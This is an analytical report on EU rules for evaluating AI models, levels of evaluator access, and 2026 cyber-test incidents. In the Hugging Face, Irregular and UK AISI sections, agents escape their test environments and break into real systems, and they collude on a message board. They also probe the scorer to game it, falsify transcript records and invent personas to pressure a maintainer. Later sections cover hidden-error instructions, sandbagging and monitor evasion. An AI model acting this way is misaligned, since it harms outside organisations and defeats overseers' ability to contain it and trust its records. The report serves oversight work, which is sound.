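In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) supported the access list but found the rules on experts weak compared with those for medicines and food. The EU's medicines agency bars experts who have worked for the drug industry in the past three years, and its food agency makes them declare interests from the past five. Because so few people are qualified, Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, proposed letting experts come straight from AI developers until August 2028 and tightening the rules after that. He also wanted to bar experts from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after an evaluation.

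The Commission added declarations of interest and the power to dismiss experts, as Uuk had recommended, but not the ban on later jobs. An expert who hopes to work for the company under evaluation still faces the temptation that Bak-Coleman criticised in AEF-1. Past contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert either. The Commission only has to take them into account.

Uuk also asked for minimum standards on the length of evaluations and for the publication of summary findings, but the adopted rules contain neither. The Commission decides how long each evaluation lasts, which gives it more freedom than METR has, but it could still rush. The lack of a duty to publish may be the bigger weakness. Outsiders cannot judge CAISI's work because it has been silent since the summer, and the rules would allow the Commission to be just as silent.

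The rules do not mention versions of a model without safeguards, although Uuk wanted them covered explicitly. This omission matters less than it seems because the developer must provide every element of the model that the evaluation needs, and skilled evaluators with the weights could train the model to stop refusing. A ready-made version would still save them time.

### Three levels of access

The Commission can demand nearly anything, but the Code leaves developers to work out what "appropriate" access means for the evaluators they bring in. Charnock and colleagues, including Stephen Casper, propose three levels of access to make the term more concrete. They build on a 2024 paper in which Casper and others argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

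| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Term in the Code | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" | Models with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

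At AL1, evaluators have black-box access and can sometimes see the model's reasoning. A version without filters or refusals removes one source of false negatives, and the reasoning can help evaluators tell whether a low score reflects a real lack of ability. At this level, evaluators can't look for dangerous behaviour that the model has not displayed.

At AL2, evaluators also get grey-box views such as word probabilities, which help with behaviour too rare to appear in a small sample. Suppose a dangerous answer is 20 words long and the model gives each word a probability of 0.7. The chance that it produces the whole answer is 0.7²⁰, or about one in 1,250. An evaluator at AL1 would need roughly 3,750 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can obtain the probabilities for that text can calculate the chance after a single query by multiplying them. However, the calculation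 covers only one exact wording, so it works best for answers the evaluator already has in mind.

AL3 adds white-box access, which includes the ability to train the model further. Further training removed sandbagging in the contest by Taylor and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues also cite evidence that evaluators who can see a model's internal activity attack its safeguards more effectively than those who only send it prompts.

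More information reduces both false negatives and false positives. For example, evaluators who know the developer's test methods and results can look where the developer didn't. They also need time to use this information. Charnock and colleagues point out that UK AISI and Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by models, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

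Evaluations do not always fit one level. METR, for example, had black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the benchmark scores and incident reports it received look more like the information at AL2. Reporting access, information and time separately would probably be clearer than giving one overall level.

The match between the three levels and the Code's three terms is also the researchers' own interpretation, which they expect to change as standards do. The AI Office has not endorsed it. Until the AI Office adopts this or another interpretation, a developer can argue that AL1 meets the Code even for a very capable model.

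*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues more bluntly for deeper access. It compares black-box testing to biology without a microscope, and argues that such tests mostly amount to asking a machine whether it is safe. This is unfair to many capability tests, because breaking into a computer is direct evidence of a model's ability, not self-description. The criticism is much stronger for propensity evaluations, because a model's awareness of being tested can distort the results.

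### What outside access could leak

A developer's weights can be worth billions, and a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards. Evaluators may also learn how to get around the developer's filters, or use a version of the model that doesn't refuse to help them commit a crime. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry what they learn at one company to its competitors.

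Developers can reduce these risks without limiting evaluators to black-box access. An API can let an evaluator read a model's internal activity, or even train it, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Companies in other industries give auditors temporary accounts that expire automatically, show them only the files they need and have them read sensitive documents in supervised rooms. Cryptographic methods might one day let evaluators check a model without seeing its secrets, but they are still too slow and cumbersome for large models. All of these measures take staff time, and few companies have people experienced in running them.

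The most detailed treatment of the problem comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. They identify seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
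- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen or misused login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

Any of these could lead to someone using the model as a weapon. The theft of METR's key to public models was a mild case of stolen login details. Losing a key to an unreleased model would have been more serious.

RUSI's access–risk matrix gives a severity rating for each of these risks under six types of access. The types range from sending the model queries to seeing its internals, its training data, the evaluation data or the computers it runs on. An evaluator and a developer can use the matrix to identify the risks of a particular test, rather than of access in general, and choose protections to match.

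Hurel and colleagues divide the protections into technical, procedural and contractual measures, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. The measures follow established security principles. Under "least privilege", evaluators get only the access their test requires, so someone who needs word probabilities does not also get the weights. Time limits on access prevent accounts from staying open after a test. "Assume breach" means planning as if an attacker had already got in, so that one stolen password does not expose everything. Proportionality helps evaluators because it rules out heavy restrictions for small risks.

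Google supported the project, and people from frontier developers took part in the workshops. Google has an interest in rules that protect its models and in a framework that makes restrictions look reasonable. The report states that its views are not necessarily Google's, and it argues for meaningful access. People from evaluation organisations also contributed, including Conrad Stosz, the lead author of AEF-1. The severity ratings deserve more caution than the list of risks because they rest on expert judgement, as there are few public cases of leaks through evaluators.

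The RUSI framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not regulators, so it does not establish how the Commission should protect the information it sees. The EU rules protect this information mainly by requiring the experts to keep it secret and to maintain security procedures, which the Commission checks before appointing them.

The Commission can make a developer disable logs of the Commission's tests, which conflicts with ordinary security practice. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails, which record who connected to a system and what they did. The Commission has good reason to restrict logs, since a developer that watched the tests could adapt its model to pass them, as Uuk points out. But without logs, the developer might not notice if someone stole the Commission's login details and used them. The Commission could solve this by keeping its own complete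 record and showing it to the developer or a neutral investigator after the evaluation, though the rules do not require this.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and the other covered copyright and training data.

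TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. She said the Commission enclosed guidance on how to carry out external evaluations, which she argued need great expertise and enough time because the models have become so hard to assess.

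On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the scientific panel contributed questions, including what the companies had since changed in their safety practices.

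Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers these incidents, arguing that it applies to models on the market and not to models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico, which quotes the official in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, expects this broad reading to lead to legal battles.

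The official's position makes practical sense, since it would be odd if a company avoided the law because its model did damage before release instead of after. But the position is hard to reconcile with a definition that excludes models in development, and it would let the Commission act only after a model had escaped. If the courts accept the lawyers' reading instead, the Commission will have to rely on the Code for outside tests before release, and the Code binds only the developers that signed it.

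By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no evaluation of a model under Article 92. An investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic was reported in October, but Virkkunen described the requests for information in November as a first step that might lead to investigations. The slow start is partly due to the law, which allows the Office to test a model for compliance only after finding the developer's information insufficient. Virkkunen's complaint that she lacked an overall picture suggests that the Office may be close to finding this with the two companies. The Office could also investigate systemic risks without waiting for their answers.

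The Commission will also need people who can use its right of access. It has hired a consortium of two consultancies, Capgemini and Wavestone, and France's national testing laboratory. ITPro reports that the group will develop tests of models' hacking abilities and carry out technical assessments on demand. Large consultancies often do business with AI developers, so the rules on conflicts of interest may be tested early if the Commission appoints such firms as independent experts. The AI Office also plans a workshop in January 2027 on evaluators who work inside developers. The Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, asks how long these evaluators should stay, who should settle disputes over the scope of their work, and when a developer may delay or redact their reports.

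## The 2026 tests that reached real systems, and the outside review of the Hugging Face breach

The incidents that the Commission asked about in November 2026 began in tests of hacking ability. Between April and July, AI agents attacked or tried to deceive real companies and people while OpenAI, the contractor Irregular and UK AISI were testing them. Testers usually turn off a model's filters for this work, so the test environment has to protect everyone outside it. An evaluator therefore needs to be able to contain a model as well as measure it.

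### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the test that led to the most serious incident, and was responsible for isolating and monitoring the agents. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but let them install software through an internal service. The agents misused this service to leave each other messages and get online.

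According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an internal team saw some of this in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July another alert revealed that agents had taken control of the software service. OpenAI added protections and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, although the leaders handling the response did not yet understand that agents had been communicating.

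Agents got out again the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The following day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. It connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about its internal systems, and told the public on 21 July.

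Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI's own timeline supports this. The agents used previously unknown software flaws, which partly excuses the first escape. That excuse is weaker for the second escape, because OpenAI restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over the service.

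The tasks also contributed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among those 198. The agents usually looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. Most had already worked out their flags, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

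OpenAI has since stopped using ExploitGym internally, removed the software service from its research environment and tightened internet access. For its Astra model, OpenAI extended monitoring to training and evaluation so staff can interrupt dangerous activity. It also promised to give outside testers a set of recommended security controls.

### Irregular and its customers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its model Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. All six runs used environments from Irregular, a company that builds and runs cyber tests for AI developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic told Claude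 in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet, and neither company noticed.

In four of the runs, Claude attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of Irregular's fictional target. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the last, a model that could not reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

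Claude mostly believed that it was attacking a simulation, so Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. This explanation is fair for the internal research version used in the last run, which stopped when it concluded its target was real. It is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which continued in all four of its runs after recognising that it had reached a real system.

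Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. An evaluator who made 300 runs, as in the earlier example of a ten-day test, would have had about a 1% chance of seeing such a failure. Reading all the transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person about 12 working years, so it was not a practical way to find these runs.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day its review began. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two it managed to contact had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic has promised to monitor test transcripts continuously and to check its contractors more rigorously.

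Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had also attacked a real website because of a matching name, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August. The Record reports that Meta also said its models had reached the internet during Irregular's tests, and that Meta blamed a misconfigured environment. Google also had a case involving Irregular.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the choice of name to human error. The company normally checks that its fictional names do not belong to anyone, but the real site was obscure and the check missed it. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests, which can include thousands of simulations, so it has little time to check each environment. It has disabled the test, expanded its manual review of what models do and set up a team to challenge the company's assumptions about containment. It also plans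 to agree the details of each test with customers in writing and to recheck names before every run.

In its account, Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three, and The Record notes that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents. Irregular also waited to publish until its customers had made their own statements. This is normal for a contractor, but it delayed an explanation from the company that knew the environment best.

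### UK AISI's open connection

UK AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It ran one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

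Sol's two actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. That rate is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules.

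UK AISI was responsible for isolation and monitoring. The activity began on 25 July, and on 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. The team noticed the data through general security monitoring, and nobody was watching the test itself as it ran. UK AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and made a public statement the next day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute now requires a reason for giving agents internet access, is adding live monitoring and will check that tasks are solvable.

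### Three different faults

| | OpenAI's own test | Irregular's tests for Anthropic | UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why agents could get online | They broke through OpenAI's controls | The two companies misunderstood the setup | UK AISI allowed it |
| Who first noticed | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a later review | UK AISI's security team |
| Time until the tester or developer found out | 9 days after the attack began | About three months for the earliest incident | 3 days |
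| Time from then to public disclosure | 1 day | 7 days | 7 days |

OpenAI had warnings and could have stopped the test, but its staff did not understand what the warnings meant. It needed clearer rules on when to stop. Anthropic and Irregular each controlled part of the other test, and neither confirmed that the whole test was isolated. Irregular, as the contractor, was responsible for the name and the environment, while Anthropic was responsible for telling its model something without checking it. Anthropic accepts that both companies could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly.

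UK AISI made an error of judgement. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic and OpenAI had let the institute switch off their filters, but UK AISI decided to combine this with an open connection and no live monitoring.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced in an update to its first statement on the breach that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, were assessing how the models had behaved. OpenAI had asked for the review, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was working for METR as a contractor.

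OpenAI first gave the investigators two days. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The extra days gave the reviewers much better evidence. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way could easily lead to an overestimate of how many agents took part. On the third visit OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. Some of these transcripts were already in the first set, so the total was about 1,300. The reviewers also had the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, and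 they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had locked away the internal model behind most of the attack, so the reviewers could not test it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents took on roles, assigned work to each other and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. These agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but believed it would help their "peers".

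OpenAI describes agents looking for answers online as a primary driver of the incident, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI also discusses the scorer, so the accounts overlap, but they suggest different remedies. Removing the impossible tasks might have stopped agents that already had their flags, while hiding the answers better would not have.

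About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. An agent could appear to run one command while running another. All the cases the reviewers found were small experiments, but the reviewers could not rule out having missed better forgeries. Falsified records are a serious problem for anyone investigating such an incident, because the transcripts are the main evidence.

### What the reviewers could not check

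Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A transcript of one million tokens has roughly 750,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read one that long and about 32 working years to read 1,300 of them. The reviewers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material and checked what they could by hand.

Sol made mistakes that the reviewers did not catch for some time. It overlooked a lot of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to take the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents look better than they were. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol, and METR could not rule out that Sol had been deceptive in its analysis. A second model from another developer would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might have objected to showing it the transcripts.

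Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, called the review "not exactly a complete study", citing the short visits and the reliance on AI. The criticism is fair by METR's own standard. METR had published a proposal for investigating such incidents the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. Investigations under that proposal would also examine how the behaviour arose in training and whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that such an investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

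The reviewers established many of those facts in six days. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the transcripts they had covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the main board. The findings on the number of agents and the course of the attack are therefore fairly reliable. The explanations of why particular agents acted as they did are less reliable, because they depend more on Sol's selection and summaries.

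The largest gap in the review came from OpenAI's limits on its scope, so more days would not have filled it. The review covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The reviewers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, response or planned remedies, so they could not investigate the 27 June decision to let the test continue, although it fell within their dates. The public knows about that decision from OpenAI. The company checked its key findings with CrowdStrike, a security company helping its lawyers, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

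### The review compared with AEF-1

AEF-1 covers evaluations of AI systems rather than investigations of incidents, but most of its conditions apply to both. The reviewers had ample computing power, and their access went far beyond the open-ended queries that the standard sets as a minimum. They had six days, well below the 20 business days that evaluators often need, and OpenAI had originally offered only two. The review is excellent on transparency, describing its data, methods and errors in enough detail for readers to decide which findings to trust.

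The reviewers had only partial control over their questions and what they could publish. Six of the seven questions they answered resembled questions from METR's own proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the review's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 and removed some details of how the main model was trained. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted it.

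METR also edited the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI, whereas it had made no changes of tone to its Codex-Max report. It acknowledged that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and few evaluators are so candid. But it was under the pressure that Bak-Coleman described, even though it had taken no fee.

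A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of the review on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents. Such a law would take time to create, whereas OpenAI's invitation let the reviewers start within nine days of the public disclosure.

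Anthropic and UK AISI have said they plan to have METR review their incidents too. One nonprofit may therefore judge two leading developers and a government institute, and it needs both developers' goodwill for its other work.

### Four additions to the minimum conditions

The incidents suggest four conditions to add to those in AEF-1. The first is that someone checks the test environment's isolation. Before a test starts, a person who did not build the environment should try to reach the internet from inside it, and should try again after any change. Anthropic and Irregular could have found their open connection this way. The check would not have found the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents used, so a tester also needs other barriers in case the first fails. If a test needs the internet, the tester should allow access only to the sites it requires.

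The second is live monitoring by people with the authority to stop a test. Irregular says this is difficult because a model in a hacking test is supposed to behave like an attacker, so ordinary security software raises alarms about legitimate work. It estimates that fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations went wrong. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would produce about 100 false alarms for every real one. An alarm for any connection to an unapproved address would be easier to act on, since nobody would need to judge whether the hacking was part of the task. The tester should also decide in advance which alarms stop the test, so that staff on call do not have to judge alone. Agents must not be able to alter the records.

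Third, evaluators need a duty to report. A contractor or institute that discovers an attack should tell the victims and the developer at once, and a public authority soon afterwards, without waiting for a customer's announcement. The organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, and might never have noticed them without its review. Publication can reasonably take longer if early details would expose a victim to further attacks.

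The last condition is clear liability. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, but this does not settle who should compensate a company whose database Claude opened. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Before a test, a contract could set out who must check the isolation, who watches the runs and who pays for damage. Small evaluators would probably need insurance or a developer's promise to cover the cost. Otherwise, they might have to give up cyber testing.

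No published standard appears to contain all four conditions. AEF-1, as Adan and colleagues and SecureBio describe it, does not require containment. The RUSI framework is mainly about protecting developers' models. UK AISI's guidelines already recommended fitting the isolation to each test's design, but they did not prevent its own incident. The EU's AI Act includes a duty to report, but it may not cover models still in testing.

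The developers and Irregular have mostly made promises so far. Irregular is preparing a white paper on safe cyber testing, with OpenAI's participation. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees scope, internet access, monitoring and stopping rules with outside testers, and would bring together institutes, evaluators and other developers to discuss shared practices. Any new rules will have to allow time for the extra work. If Irregular still has only two or three days for each round of tests, checking that the test environment is isolated will leave it less time to test the model.

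## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The METR and Redwood reviewers who investigated the Hugging Face breach spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could not search the company's systems themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outsiders stay longer and see more, as embedded evaluators who would work inside the company with access to its internal systems and staff.

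### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first pledge on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for slower AI development. According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, he proposed that all frontier developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that each developer follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and assess whether its models are aligned, meaning they behave as their developers intend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that his company would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access".

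That would be a large change, because employees can look for things nobody told them about. A researcher at a developer can usually search internal documents, read colleagues' discussions and ask whoever knows the answer. An outsider who can see only a fixed set of files has to know in advance where a problem might be.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators should be able to observe models during training, follow the company's decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. They could then find out, for example, whether a company runs its safety filter on the copy of a model that its own engineers use.

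An ongoing placement would also let evaluators warn about dangers that arise during training or internal use, before the usual tests.

A Reuters story in the Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, reports that developers fear embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed the idea of embedding evaluators but cautioned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. Companies can restrict some of what evaluators see and still keep their pledges, since they don't let every employee see everything either.

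### Accenture's work at Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after the essay, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Its staff will test Anthropic's models, try to make them misbehave, assess their alignment and check their safeguards.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Spread evenly, that is at least $200 million a year from each company, more than twice UK AISI's annual budget. But these sums are expectations rather than a contract price, and "capacity" could include recruitment, training and work for other clients, so they are not a budget for testing Anthropic's models.

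Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, an AFP story in The Straits Times, Anthropic justified this by the urgency of the work and said the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". The two companies also do other business together. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

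On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". They wrote that frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluators' organisations or do other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators include the same rule on ownership and business, which Accenture appears to break.

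Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI. If it published a report that damaged confidence in Claude, it could lose work, or at least be embarrassed in front of clients to whom it had recommended Claude. As a big customer, it arguably also has good reason to test Claude honestly, because it will suffer if Claude is unsafe. Pooled funding would remove the direct fee but not the conflict created by Accenture's work for clients.

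ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to announce embedded evaluators besides Accenture within weeks, and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. Anthropic was also talking to METR and other nonprofits about piloting "elements" of embedded evaluation, which the nonprofits would fund themselves.

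METR takes no payment from developers, so it would avoid the fee problem, but critics question its independence too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR is also small. CNBC (2026) counted fewer than 50 full-time staff on its website in October, when METR already had work from OpenAI and reviews of the incidents at Anthropic and UK AISI to do.

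Anthropic's description of the access is close to Amodei's pledge, but the company acknowledged that many details were "still being worked out" and that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The September announcements show who will do the work and who pays, but not whether Accenture's staff have since received an employee's access or what they have found.

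### The four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI has disclosed much more about its terms, which also makes it easier to criticise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They will study models during training and internal use, before public release. OpenAI says the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September.

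| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models secretly work against OpenAI, and would OpenAI notice? | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce bad behaviour that its own checks missed? | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | What do models' internals reveal during training, and how can OpenAI correct problems? |
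| Team | Six people | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Duration | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Not reported |
| Main access | Selected models, training data and results, monitoring systems, approved staff | Versions of the model from the run, records of its attempts, monitoring records | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety documents, approved staff | Models' internal activity |
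| Output | Two public reports | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions | Findings, with nothing public on models used only internally | Advice to OpenAI's researchers, and some published findings |

#### Apollo Research

Apollo will assess four claims, which the newsletter thezvi quotes from OpenAI's announcement. They concern subversion, meaning secret work by a model against its developer's intentions:

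- training did not give models an incentive for subversion
- demanding tests do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- their reasoning would give it away if they did

There is already some reason to doubt the first claim. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes an earlier finding by OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user.

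To investigate the incentive, Apollo will get records of reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful attempts. The records include the rewards and, where available, the model's reasoning, so Apollo can look for attempts in which a model reasoned about hiding a mistake, hid it and received a high reward. Apollo can also query versions of the model saved during training to see whether such behaviour became more common.

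The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection. Suppose a model attempts subversion three times, and OpenAI's monitors have an independent 80% chance of catching each attempt. The chance that they miss all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so a clean record would be good evidence that the model hadn't made three attempts. If they catch only 20%, the chance that they miss all three is 0.8³, or about 51%, and a clean record would be weak evidence. It therefore makes sense that Apollo plans to cover detection and internal use in the same report.

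Six people working for four months would provide about 520 person-days, whereas the three reviewers of the Hugging Face breach provided at most 18. That is a great improvement, but Apollo has not announced when the pilot will start.

#### METR

OpenAI intends METR to do two assessments. In the first, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can examine records of the model's attempts and compare saved versions of the model, which could reveal when a misaligned behaviour first appeared. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more.

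The second assessment would test how well OpenAI monitors its models. The two organisations have agreed to it in principle but have not settled its scope. It would follow a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The researchers found several weaknesses in its monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its working safeguards, but they have not verified the repairs.

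#### Transluce

Transluce, which founded the network behind AEF-1, will study the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI uses in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. For example, if every test puts the model in an obviously artificial situation, Transluce could point out that good scores may reflect the model's awareness of being tested.

The planned second stage may be more revealing than the first because it would give Transluce information on how test results influence decisions to release a model. An excellent test does little good if managers ignore its result, and outsiders have rarely been able to check whether that happens.

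#### Goodfire

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity. Its researchers will use the company's software to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them.

This may be the most useful of the four agreements for making models safer, but it is the weakest as an independent check. If Goodfire helped correct a training run and then reported that the resulting model was well aligned, it would partly be assessing its own work. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

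### The rules the assessors work under

OpenAI drew up protocols for the assessments with input from the assessors. Under these protocols, each assessor first agrees with OpenAI on what it will study and what access, resources and safety arrangements it needs. Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, particular models and set periods. If Apollo found an unrelated problem, such as a weakness in protections against biological misuse, it would have no automatic right to investigate it. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors that right.

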